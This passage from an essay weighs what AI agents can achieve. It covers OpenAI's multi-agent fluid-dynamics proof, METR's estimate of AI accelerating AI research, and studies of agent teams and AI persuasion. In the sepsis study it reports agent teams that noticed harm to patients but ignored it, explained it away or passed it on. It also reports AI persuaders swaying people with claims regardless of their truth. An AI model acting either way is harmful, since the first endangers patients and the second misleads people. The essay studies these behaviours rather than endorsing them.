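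The way OpenAI organised the agents resembles a collective brain. Its researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. They then used another AI tool to collect each group's most useful ideas and passed these on to the other groups. Derex and Boyd had found that people did best in large groups whose members were only partly connected. But people organised the agents, rather than the agents organising themselves. People chose the problems, divided the groups and decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after they saw the Euler result.

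### The dispute over credit

The proof depends on an outside force acting on the fluid, which most experts had left out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that this force might be the way to make the equations break down. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach with Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic. They used language models too, and in August 2026 they proved that the Euler equations break down under a smooth force.

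OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that it later realised were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster wrote that he knew of almost nobody else working on the version of the problem with a force, so he saw a warning sign when he heard that OpenAI's proof used one. He added that he did not know how OpenAI's model had found the proof and was not accusing anyone. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and that it gave the agents every official version of the problem, including those with a force. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

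Even if OpenAI's account is right, the agents built on a great deal of human work. People had written down the equations, worked out partial results and turned a vague question into a precise one. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they had access to much of the published mathematics. The rumour also helped, because it suggested that the problem was worth millions of dollars of computing.

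Two teams reached closely related results within weeks of each other, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already available, as with Darwin and Wallace. But many mathematicians had access to the same literature and did not find a proof. The case supports Grace's guess that machines will be good at absorbing human knowledge, and it counts against the view that inherited knowledge makes ability unimportant.

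### When a team does worse than one agent

A large group of agents can also behave worse than a single one. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to one agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both with these patients, so the agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money.

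The teams accepted many more. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. With the two weakest models, the gap was about 1 and 5 points. The pattern reversed on a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's ability when it works alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave.

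Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer finished its own part, and the teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data. Agents that noticed a danger were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. The researchers had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the news results much less well.

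Psychologists have described the same problem in people since 1968, when John Darley and Bibb Latané found that bystanders are slower to help in an emergency if they think others are present. The programmers had settled roles, but none of those roles covered the patients' safety, which complicates Xunzi's view that settled roles make a group strong. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety, much as Protagoras thought every citizen of a city needs a sense of justice, did not solve the problem. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

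These teams may have been just as capable. A program that treats fewer patients costs less, so the teams had chosen a different balance between the two goals, though a worse one if judged by what the same model chose alone. The study also covers only Anthropic's models. Mathematics may suit large teams better than medicine, because a proof checker rejects a faulty step no matter which agent should have caught it.

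### Persuasion

An AI agent without a body can still change the world if it can persuade people to act. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments, involving 6,923 people, that compared AI systems with human persuaders. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text and then rated it again. AI systems moved their opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight hours preparing.

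In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7p more on average, and those who talked to the AI system gave about 21p more.

The AI systems' advantage in changing opinions came mostly from how much they could write. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and it mattered little whether the claims were true. An advantage from writing speed counts as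 power from intelligence only if writing fast is part of intelligence.

Most of the effect also wore off. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI system nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas most people can close a chat window. AI systems can act on the world by persuading people, but only if they have an audience, as we would expect from Grace's argument about social position.

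### Fast proofs and slow trials

Another AI model took 17 hours to put the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check. Solutions to most practical problems take longer to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Those tests came before OpenAI's new model, so they may understate what agents can do now.

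Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They do not think such delays are fixed, and they want to find out whether drug testing could become faster. They also say self-driving cars are safer than human drivers but still meet resistance. These cars can already act in the physical world, and the remaining obstacle is whether people allow them to.

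A system that works well in development may also fail in use. In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate when its developer tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool is much older than today's agents, but better reasoning would not have removed the need to try it on real patients and wait to see who became ill.

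Laboratories run by AI can shorten the wait for experimental results, but only by a limited amount. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, spent 17 days mixing and heating powders according to recipes chosen by software. Its developers reported that it made more than 35 of almost 60 target compounds. Other chemists examined the data and argued that none of these was a new material. The robots could work through the night, but samples still had to spend hours in the furnace, and people spent months arguing over what the lab had made.

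AI agents have so far been most impressive where feedback is quick and reliable, as in the wheel experiments. Reshaping the physical environment, as in farming, mostly involves slower feedback.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research provides a lot of quick feedback, since a program either runs or fails and a benchmark gives a score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how much AI now contributes to this research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

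*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. If the pace has doubled and that share is right, the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

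Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A doubled pace does not show that the acceleration will compound, because research would continue at the new speed if AI assistance stopped getting more useful. But Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

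This makes it harder to observe what intelligence can achieve without recursive self-improvement. Researchers can still test a fixed model, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, and the result does not depend on how the model was made. But such tests last hours or days, while human history provides tens of thousands of years of evidence about what one kind of mind can do as its knowledge accumulates.

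No AI model has had a comparable chance. Companies replace their models within months, increasingly with help from the models they are replacing, and OpenAI changed models even during the 88 hours. If agents gain much more influence over the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether speed, copying and human knowledge would have been enough without newer models. A company could find out by running agents on one unchanged model for a decade while they build up their own notes and tools, but it would have little commercial reason to wait.
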